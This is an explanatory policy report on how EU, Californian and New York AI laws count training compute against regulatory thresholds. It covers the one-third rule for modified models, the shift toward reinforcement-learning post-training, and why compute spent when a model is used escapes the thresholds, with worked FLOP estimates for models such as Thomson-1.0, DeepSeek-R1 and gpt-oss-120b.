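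The compute used to train the parent model is an omission, since the Commission left it out from the start. Small models are cheaper to run, so companies have a commercial reason to distil. An increase in distillation would therefore not in itself show that anyone was avoiding the law.

### Thomson 1's published count

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed compute count. It describes two models that Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, developed with Imperial College London and others. The team took two openly available Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained them further, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work.

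The team used the Commission's hardware-based method, the familiar product of chips, speed and seconds, with speed split into the chips' peak and the share of it they achieved. For the larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large, the longest stage was continued pre-training on new text, with 128 chips running for just under 12 days:

$$128 \times 1{,}021{,}968 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.85 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

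Adding the other stages gives the total.

| Stage of Thomson-1.0-Large | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.50 × 10²³ | 54% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.78 × 10²³ | 39% |
| Judge models scoring outputs | 2.6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Total | 4.60 × 10²³ | |

The judge models are language models that graded Thomson's answers during reinforcement learning, running on 32 dedicated chips. The Commission's rules exempt the compute used to train a judge. They don't list running one as exempt, and doing so contributes to the final model's abilities, so Chen and colleagues had good grounds for including it. Judging made up about 10% of the smaller Thomson model's total compute. A developer who interpreted "reward models" more generously could leave this out, which would make the count about 10% lower even without measurement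 error.

Measurement error is larger. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they wait for data and for each other. The team measured 85% of peak in continued pre-training but only 35% in the first stage of reinforcement learning, with a spread of 16.5 percentage points either way. If it had assumed 30% throughout, the total would have been about 2.1 × 10²³, and at full speed 7.1 × 10²³, more than three times as much. Using measured speeds narrows this range considerably. Even if both stages of reinforcement learning were off by their full spread in the same direction, the total would change by only about 16%, well inside the Commission's margin. However, the large model's figures still rely on speeds measured while training the small one.

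The count omits any compute used to rephrase and enhance the training text, which the developers probably did with other models. That compute belongs in the total if the rephrased text is private, but compute for research that produced only lessons for the staff does not. The final training run cost less than $450,000, while the whole programme cost roughly $40 million, including salaries, data and earlier experiments. The two figures are not comparable, but they show how little of the effort a count of the final run can include.

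Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson Reuters is exempt from the systemic-risk duties because 4.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations is far below the 10²⁵ threshold. The largest omission from their figure is the original training of the Qwen model. The Commission tells developers who start from existing weights to include the compute that produced them, but Thomson Reuters may not have to, because a separate rule covers companies that modify other people's models.

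### The one-third rule

The European Commission did not want to impose a model developer's duties on each of the thousands of companies that modify models they did not build. A company therefore becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission describes this as an exceptional case and acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold today. A company that reaches it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to pose systemic risk too, and the company takes on the full set of duties.

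The fraction makes the rule fair to modifiers of both small and large models, since further training on the same data takes more compute when the model is bigger. But it leaves a gap when two independent companies train the same model in turn. For example, an independent company could download the model above as it was before reinforcement learning, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and add 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.17 × 10²⁵ would have put the original developer over the threshold if it had done all the training itself. But the second company used only 30% of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and neither company has a count above 10²⁵. The original developer couldn't avoid the threshold by hiring a contractor to do the same work, because the rule covers only companies that act independently.

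Someone who doesn't know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, must use a fallback limit. If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²². For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the ordinary limit is 3 × 10²⁴, which is 90 times the fallback. A developer who doesn't publish a model's training compute can therefore leave people who adapt it, and can't estimate the figure, with a much lower limit.

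Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to modify an Alibaba model into Thomson-1.0-Large. Under the one-third rule, it becomes a provider if Alibaba used less than three times that, about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train the original. The base model has 397 billion parameters but activates only 17 billion for each token, and the developers apply the six-operations formula to the active ones. By that formula, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 13.5 trillion tokens. Two much smaller models among the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion. If the base model was too, its training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The modification would then have used about an eighth of the original compute, and Thomson Reuters would not be a provider. Even if it were, the combined total would probably be well below 10²⁵ FLOP. The developers' conclusion is therefore likely to be right, though the one-third rule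 explains it better than the total does.

The team's results suggest how much a company can improve an existing model while staying below the EU threshold. On the team's own collection of benchmarks, which leans heavily towards legal work, the larger model averaged 78.5, up from 73.0 for the original Qwen model and close to the 79.5 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The team chose open models to save money and to control its own system, and it never came near the EU threshold, so this looks like drift rather than an attempt to avoid the rules. Modifying an open model became the cheapest way to get a good one while the rules were still built around companies that train their own.

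Developers could also deliberately build a frontier-level model below a threshold, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for doing so. The Commission's rule on existing weights covers two of them, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model, at least for a company that is the provider. The one-third rule covers a third technique, fine-tuning a smaller model, but only when the fine-tuning is very large. The fourth is to spend more compute when the model is used, and none of that compute counts.

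### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its 10²⁶ threshold for a "frontier model". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute itself specifies what counts, whereas Europeans have to work this out from a recital and non-binding guidelines.

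The Californian text is much less detailed on other matters and doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples, parent models or an error margin. The model with 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the threshold in any case. A Californian developer could reasonably count only the 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the distilled student itself, since generating data is not obviously part of a training run.

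SB 53 also treats companies that modify models more simply than the EU does. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Thomson Reuters would be exempt however much compute Alibaba had used, and no company needs to know another's training compute. This leaves a gap like the EU's, but larger. A company could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to someone else's model that took 9 × 10²⁵ and remain below the threshold, though the resulting model had used 1.8 × 10²⁶. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the compute count often doesn't decide who has them.

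New York's legislators tried to close the gap for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million, so nobody would have had to add the parent's compute to the student's. The student in the example used less than a tenth of the compute needed to qualify on its own, but the law would have covered it if that compute cost more than $5 million.

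Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's, and lawmakers have since amended it. The 2025 distillation clause is therefore more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to what New York's developers must now count.

### Amendments and verification

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. None of these changes alters what developers count as training compute. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force, and there was no sign of a change by late November. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, and acknowledges in its guidance that it must do so when technology requires.

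The guidelines also appear unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them to 18 July 2026, but the Commission published them exactly a year earlier, so the year is probably a mistake. Thomson's developers were still using the 2025 counting method in August 2026.

Regulators depend on developers' own figures. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to continue doing so now that it can fine them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) reports that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' compute claims. For now, an inspector who doubted a reported 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would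 have to start with the company's own logs.

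## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

EU and Californian law count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they give every operation the same weight at every stage of training. When developers first used reinforcement learning on a large scale, each operation improved their models far more than another operation of pre-training would have. As a result, some models trained with modest amounts of compute matched models trained with much more. Some developers now use more compute after pre-training than during it, and outsiders can rarely tell how much.

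### Learning by trial and error

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. The company's engineers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. They trained it on maths, programming and logic problems because a computer can check the answers. Each training step had four parts.

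1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. It chooses words partly at random, so the 16 answers differ.
2. A program scored the answers. It compared maths results with the known solutions, ran code against tests, and gave credit for using the right format.
3. The software compared each score with the average for that question.
4. It adjusted the model's parameters so that above-average answers became more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model could move in one step.

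The updated model then wrote the next batch of answers. DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

The comparison in the third part uses the formula

$$A = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every answer gets zero, and the model learns nothing from that question even though writing the answers used compute.

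Over the whole run, the model's score on AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though nobody had shown it worked examples of how to reason. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. To make R1, the model it released to the public, DeepSeek started again from the same base, added example answers, and used two rounds of reinforcement learning.

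Writing the answers takes about half or more of the time in each step. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite other teams' measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. In their own tests, the share was 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for longer ones.

Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so writing accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the model learns once from everything it writes. Writing takes more time than that share suggests because the model produces one token at a time, which leaves the chips partly idle, and because chips that finish early often have to wait for the longest answer. Compute estimates based on chip-hours can therefore be too high. If Thomson's developers had applied their pre-training chip speed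 to the first stage of reinforcement learning, they would have overstated that stage's compute more than twofold.

### From one hundredth to most of the total

Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute AI developers use.

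OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. It did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and maths questions, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to the new method rather than to a large increase in training compute. OpenAI later said it had trained o3, the next model, with ten times as much compute as o1. OpenAI almost certainly meant the reinforcement learning stage, but it gave no absolute figure for either model.

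DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored about as well as o1, so researchers used it to guess how much compute o1 had needed. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the 3 × 10²⁴ used for its base model. The estimate is based on the assumption that the model generated about two trillion tokens.

DeepSeek's later disclosures point to much less. With its published limits on answer length, R1-Zero could have written at most about 0.21 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so at eight operations per parameter the run took at most

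$$8 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.1 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is a tenth of the earlier estimate. R1's own reinforcement learning came on top of this but took less than half as much chip time. Together, R1-Zero, R1 and the example answers took 147,000 chip-hours. The software developer Simon Willison reports 2,788,000 for the base model, so everything after pre-training added about 5%. The costs give the same proportion: Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the later training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base.

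The table compares post-training with pre-training for several models. The first two figures come from Epoch.

| Model | Compute after pre-training, as a share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 0.01% (reinforcement learning only) |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Under 1% (reinforcement learning only) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 5%, by chip-hours |
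| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 100% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | About 570% |

The figure for Grok 4 is Toby Ord's reading of a chart in xAI's launch video, given in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). In November 2025 Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

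Cursor, which makes software for programmers, wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. It added that the compute for post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". The announcement did not give a FLOP figure or name the base model.

Cursor says that it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. That is about 5.7 times the base model's compute (85 ÷ 15), or 17 times the EU's threshold for modified models, which is one-third of the base model's compute.

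Composer 2.5 may also have passed the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, pre-training took 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's additions would then come to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold even without counting the base. The token count is an assumption, and Cursor may have calculated its 85% in money or chip-hours instead of operations. If the 85% does refer to operations, the additions alone pass the threshold as long as the base took more than about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

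### GPT-5 and the value of an operation

OpenAI used roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT until GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, the model before it. OpenAI has not published the compute used for either run.

Epoch's explanation starts from the old ratio of pre-training to post-training spending. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling the post-training budget is cheap, and from about September 2024 it helped at least as much as tripling the pre-training budget. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of new post-training matches the older model, which cost $202 million,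 so each dollar of the new post-training replaces about $90 of pre-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

A FLOP total counts every operation equally, even though an operation in reinforcement learning can add more to a model's capabilities than one in pre-training. A methane inventory has a similar flaw when it assigns a broken tank the average emission factor for all tanks. The FLOP total includes reinforcement learning, but in the first years of the method's use after pre-training, the total gave it far too little weight.

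OpenAI's total research compute probably rose even as the final training run shrank. Epoch estimates from press reports of OpenAI's spending and projections that this compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Much of it went to experiments, which the EU's count largely leaves out.

### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Ord argues that the gains from reinforcement learning that take little compute are nearly over. He compares two ways to raise a reasoning model's score, giving it more reinforcement learning or letting it write more tokens before it answers. Using 100 times as many tokens typically raises a score from 20% to 80%, an average of 30 points for each tenfold increase. He finds this on tests including AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, and with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

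For reinforcement learning, he used the charts OpenAI showed when it launched its models. On the o1 chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. A later chart covers o1 and o3 together, and there a 10,000-fold increase raised it from about 26% to 88%, or roughly 15 points per tenfold increase. A gain of 60 points at that rate takes four tenfold increases:

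$$10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

A developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the same gain as 100 times more compute when running the model. In general, the factor for reinforcement learning is the square of the factor for running the model. Ord checked this against o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. That fits the rule, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.

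Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pre-training compute, about one GPT generation, improves a model as much as 1,000 times more compute in use. By the square rule, the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it compounds the errors in two rough relationships.

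The extra compute needed to scale up reinforcement learning depends on how much the developer already uses. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute, or about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pre-training compute, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute, and that they cannot do so again.

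Ord's data are limited. OpenAI has published training curves for only one kind of test, and Ord says other companies usually keep theirs confidential. Epoch notes that the presenters of the o3 chart did not explain what its horizontal axis measured, although reinforcement learning compute is the only reading that makes much sense. Ord finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same score, and says this would fit a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But this is an unconfirmed prediction, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had.

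Part of the poor return Ord describes may come from answers growing longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute buys only ten times as many steps. The score would then rise half as fast per tenfold increase in compute, even if each step improved the model as much as before. R1-Zero's answers did lengthen steadily during training. Developers could limit the length, so the 10,000-fold figure may reflect how OpenAI trained o1 and o3 more than it reflects reinforcement learning in general.

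Another objection is that reinforcement learning raises the limit on a model's performance. Extra tokens eventually stop helping, and more training can delay that point, so a less trained model may never reach some scores however long it works. Ord agrees that most of the value lies here, but replies that the developer then has to pay for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning can also teach skills that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as using a programmer's tools, and a maths test cannot measure those.

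Cursor reported that Composer 1.5 kept improving through a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning, especially on difficult tasks. But Cursor sells the model, and its evidence is an internal benchmark.

If Ord is right, the EU's threshold should capture gains from reinforcement learning better from now on. A model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning has a total of 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total to 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to affect the total much, but a developer who wants large gains from it now has to add enough to raise the total substantially.

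### Capable models below 10²⁵

DeepSeek-R1 is well below the EU threshold on every estimate. The base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest estimate for reinforcement learning brings the total to 3.6 × 10²⁴. OpenAI doesn't publish totals, but Ord puts the pre-training behind its reasoning models at around 10²⁵, so those models were probably close to the threshold or above it.

DeepSeek's own comparison shows how little that difference mattered on some tests.

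| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths, %) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions, %) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in maths and programming and easily beat GPT-4o, after further training that added about 5% to its base model's training compute. It scored well below o1 and GPT-4o on factual questions. This makes sense if models learn most of their facts in pre-training, because practising maths problems does not teach a model facts such as who won an obscure prize. DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

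Llama-Nemotron Ultra allows a cleaner comparison, since its compute is public. Nvidia developed it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch describes Ultra's benchmark scores as comparable to those of R1 and o1. R1 therefore reached a similar level with less than a tenth of the compute.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, is closer to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. OpenAI reports that its training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format and 2 × 10¹⁵ in the 8-bit format. At 30% of the 16-bit speed, the run comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a third of the 8-bit speed, which is also plausible, it comes to about 5 × 10²⁴. The run would have passed the threshold only if the chips had averaged more than 66% of their 8-bit peak.

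But OpenAI gives those hours in a section on pre-training, so they probably leave out the later stages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes a "high-compute RL stage" similar to the one for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Outsiders can't rule out that this stage took as much compute as pre-training, as RL apparently did for Grok 4. If it did, an estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ would double to 10²⁵, which is exactly the threshold.

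LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, puts gpt-oss-120b nearly level with o4-mini on core reasoning tests. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's compute either, so this shows that gpt-oss-120b was good, but not that it matched a model above the threshold.

A model can score well on tests without being dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI also trained a version as an attacker might, to maximize its capability in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks, and that version did not reach "High" either. So if the threshold left this model out, leaving it out was consistent with OpenAI's own assessment of the risk.

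More training compute still helps among otherwise similar models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every setting. Compute is a poor guide to performance when models come from different developers with different methods, which is the comparison a legal threshold requires.

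### Estimating before the run and checking afterwards

The Commission wants developers to estimate their total compute before pre-training begins, but they may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until much later. Cursor increased its reinforcement learning 20-fold within a few months, on a base model it already had. A large pre-training run can take months, and Epoch mentions an estimate that developers can scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months.

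Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning. The total is 8.2 × 10²⁴, so the developer doesn't have to notify anyone. Six months later a competitor releases a better model, and the developer decides to do 20 times as much reinforcement learning, or 4 × 10²⁴, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The first estimate was honest, and a prompt notification would still be on time. But the office that expected to learn about large models before training would learn about this one after most of the training was done.

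Even a developer with a fixed plan may find it hard to predict how much compute a run will use, because the compute for each step depends on the length of the answers, which changes as the model learns. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length after 8,200 steps, and the answers became much longer. Gholipour and colleagues add that the share of time spent generating answers varies with the task, the size of the model and the number of answers per question, so figures from one run may not apply to the next.

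Checking the figure from outside is even harder. Anyone can roughly estimate an open model's pre-training compute from its size and the amount of training text its developer reports. For reinforcement learning, they would need to know how many answers the model wrote, how long they were and how many times the developer trained on them, none of which can be determined from the finished model. Even for R1, whose developer published more than most, the early estimate was probably several times too high.

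Benchmark scores don't help much in estimating how much compute a model's reinforcement learning used. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra both scored impressively, but Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning took under 10²⁰ FLOP for the first and about 10²³ FLOP for the second, a difference of at least about a thousandfold. Both models had first learned from answers written by other reasoning models, which probably accounts for part of their scores.

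Sometimes outsiders don't know which model the developer started with. When Cursor released its first Composer, someone asked one of its researchers whether it was a modified open model. According to Willison, the researcher replied that the company's main focus was on post-training. An inspector would need to know the base model to apply the EU's one-third rule.

### Why developers made the switch

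There is no public evidence that any company chose reinforcement learning to stay below a compute threshold. The EU's total includes reinforcement learning, so moving 10²⁴ FLOP there from pre-training leaves the total unchanged. A developer benefits only if reinforcement learning is the more efficient use of compute, in which case it has a commercial reason to switch anyway.

The timing also suggests drift. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and released o1 in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies in the United States and China then released their own reasoning models within months of each other.

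The known motives are commercial. Epoch attributes OpenAI's choice with GPT-5 to better returns from post-training and to a shortage of time, because rivals, above all Anthropic, had overtaken it in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. The blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that developers kept frontier models small because other parts of training gave better performance for much less money. These are outsiders' interpretations, and a company that was avoiding a threshold would be unlikely to say so.

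US export controls may have influenced DeepSeek. It trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of faster ones, and Epoch suggests that scarce compute would push the company to be more efficient. If so, the controls helped to produce a capable model with a low FLOP count. This displacement would affect what the EU's threshold covers, even though the threshold didn't cause it.

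The best evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold would be a cluster of models with total compute just under 10²⁵, but too few developers publish totals to check for one. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, so it at least does not seem to be trying to stay under the threshold.

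## Compute spent when a model is used

EU and Californian law count the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the compute the model uses to reason each time someone asks it a question after release.

One answer takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. It uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer that used 10,000 times as much compute would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the model could write 4.5 million such answers before the total matched pre-training.

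Adding the compute from all use to a model's training total would mostly measure how popular the model is. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, imagine 300 million people who each ask a model one question a day and get 1,000 tokens back. Over a year that makes about 110 trillion tokens, which take roughly ten times as much compute as training a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model's capability for any one user depends on the compute per question, which one customer can raise 10,000-fold on their own. Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that today's thresholds are meant to pick out dangerous objects, and that a threshold including use would depend on what people do with the object.

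### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

The simplest way to spend more compute on a question is to let the model write more tokens before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that an ordinary model would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on three maths and science tests. The reasoning model's advantage comes from both its reinforcement learning and its longer answers.

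A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 460. The same formula gives the chance that a satellite catches a leak in several passes.

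Making many attempts helps only if someone can tell which one is right. A program can run code against tests or check a formal proof, but most questions have no automatic check. Suppose a second model judges the answers and approves every right one, along with 5% of the wrong ones. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, it approves those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so an approved answer picked at random has about a 17% chance of being right. With 10,000 attempts and the same success rate, it approves 100 right answers and about 500 wrong ones, and the chance is still about 17%.

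Villalobos and Atkinson found this kind of plateau in data from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs, when it could submit only ten of its attempts. When it could submit all of them, extra attempts kept helping throughout the range of the data. On an easier set of maths problems, extra attempts stopped helping even with unlimited submissions. Assuming that attempts are independent therefore probably overstates the benefit of making more of them, because a model that lacks the idea a problem needs will fail every time.

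Search uses the compute to explore partial answers. A program that plays a board game can use its neural network to suggest a few moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own next moves, and explore the most promising branches. Choosing one move may require thousands of calls to the network. Villalobos and Atkinson tested this on the game Hex with agents of different sizes. At low levels of play, an agent trained with a tenth of another's compute could match it by using about 40 times as much compute on search. Close to perfect play, larger networks alone were not enough to improve the agents further, and they needed more search. Language models can search over lines of reasoning in a similar way.

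People can combine these methods, up to a point. Villalobos and Atkinson expect the gains from two methods to add up only if the methods work differently, so combining search with repeated sampling would add little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that spending a fixed budget on one long attempt leaves room for a lengthy piece of work, while splitting it across several short attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

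### Ord's rule of thumb

In February 2025 Ord turned all this into an argument against relying on training compute thresholds. He suggested a rule of thumb for comparing a model that gets extra compute at use with one that has had more pre-training. It works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{inference}$$

His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual compute at use. The extra compute is four orders of magnitude, so the rule gives

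$$24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$$

and the model should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this up to 10²⁷. The rounding makes no legal difference, because either figure is above California's threshold and more than 60 times the EU's. By the same rule, the model would need only 27 times the usual compute to match one at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's.

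The 0.7 is a rough figure. Ord's sources suggest that ten times more inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training. His example therefore comes out anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, a 100-fold range.

Ord saw that the rule could not hold indefinitely, because many methods reach a plateau. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. He thought developers were quickly raising the amount of compute at which the plateau occurs, and pointed to a chart of scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and scored far higher. But they are different models with different training, so the chart doesn't show what 10,000 times as much compute would do for either one.

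By October 2025, Ord had softened the argument. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he drops the formula and says that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. He keeps the 10²⁴ example but no longer sees it as a reason to abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also gain from extra compute at use, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold.

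That defence works for finding the most capable model in the world, but less well for finding every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Ord gives the example of a thief who wants a stolen model's help with biological or chemical weapons. The thief has only a few questions and can use enormous amounts of compute on each, so more models become good enough. The EU's code of practice tells developers to allow for compute at use when they assess their most advanced models, but developers have no such duty for models below the threshold.

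### How far the exchange goes

Ord's example works only if compute spent using a model can be traded for training compute over four orders of magnitude. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far this trade-off extends for different kinds of task by studying older systems such as AlphaCode and the Hex agents. The last column shows the results of applying their ranges to Ord's model.

| Kind of task | Extra compute at use | Training compute it can replace | A 10²⁴ FLOP model performs like one trained with |
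|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | 10²⁵ |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 10²⁶ |
| Tasks with a cheap check and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |

On these estimates, Ord's model reaches 10²⁷ only on tasks whose results are easy to check, and it needs at least ten times more compute during use than he assumes. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in that last row because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. They expect few economically important tasks to fall in it, but their examples include hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. Hacking is one of the dangers that frontier AI rules are meant to address.

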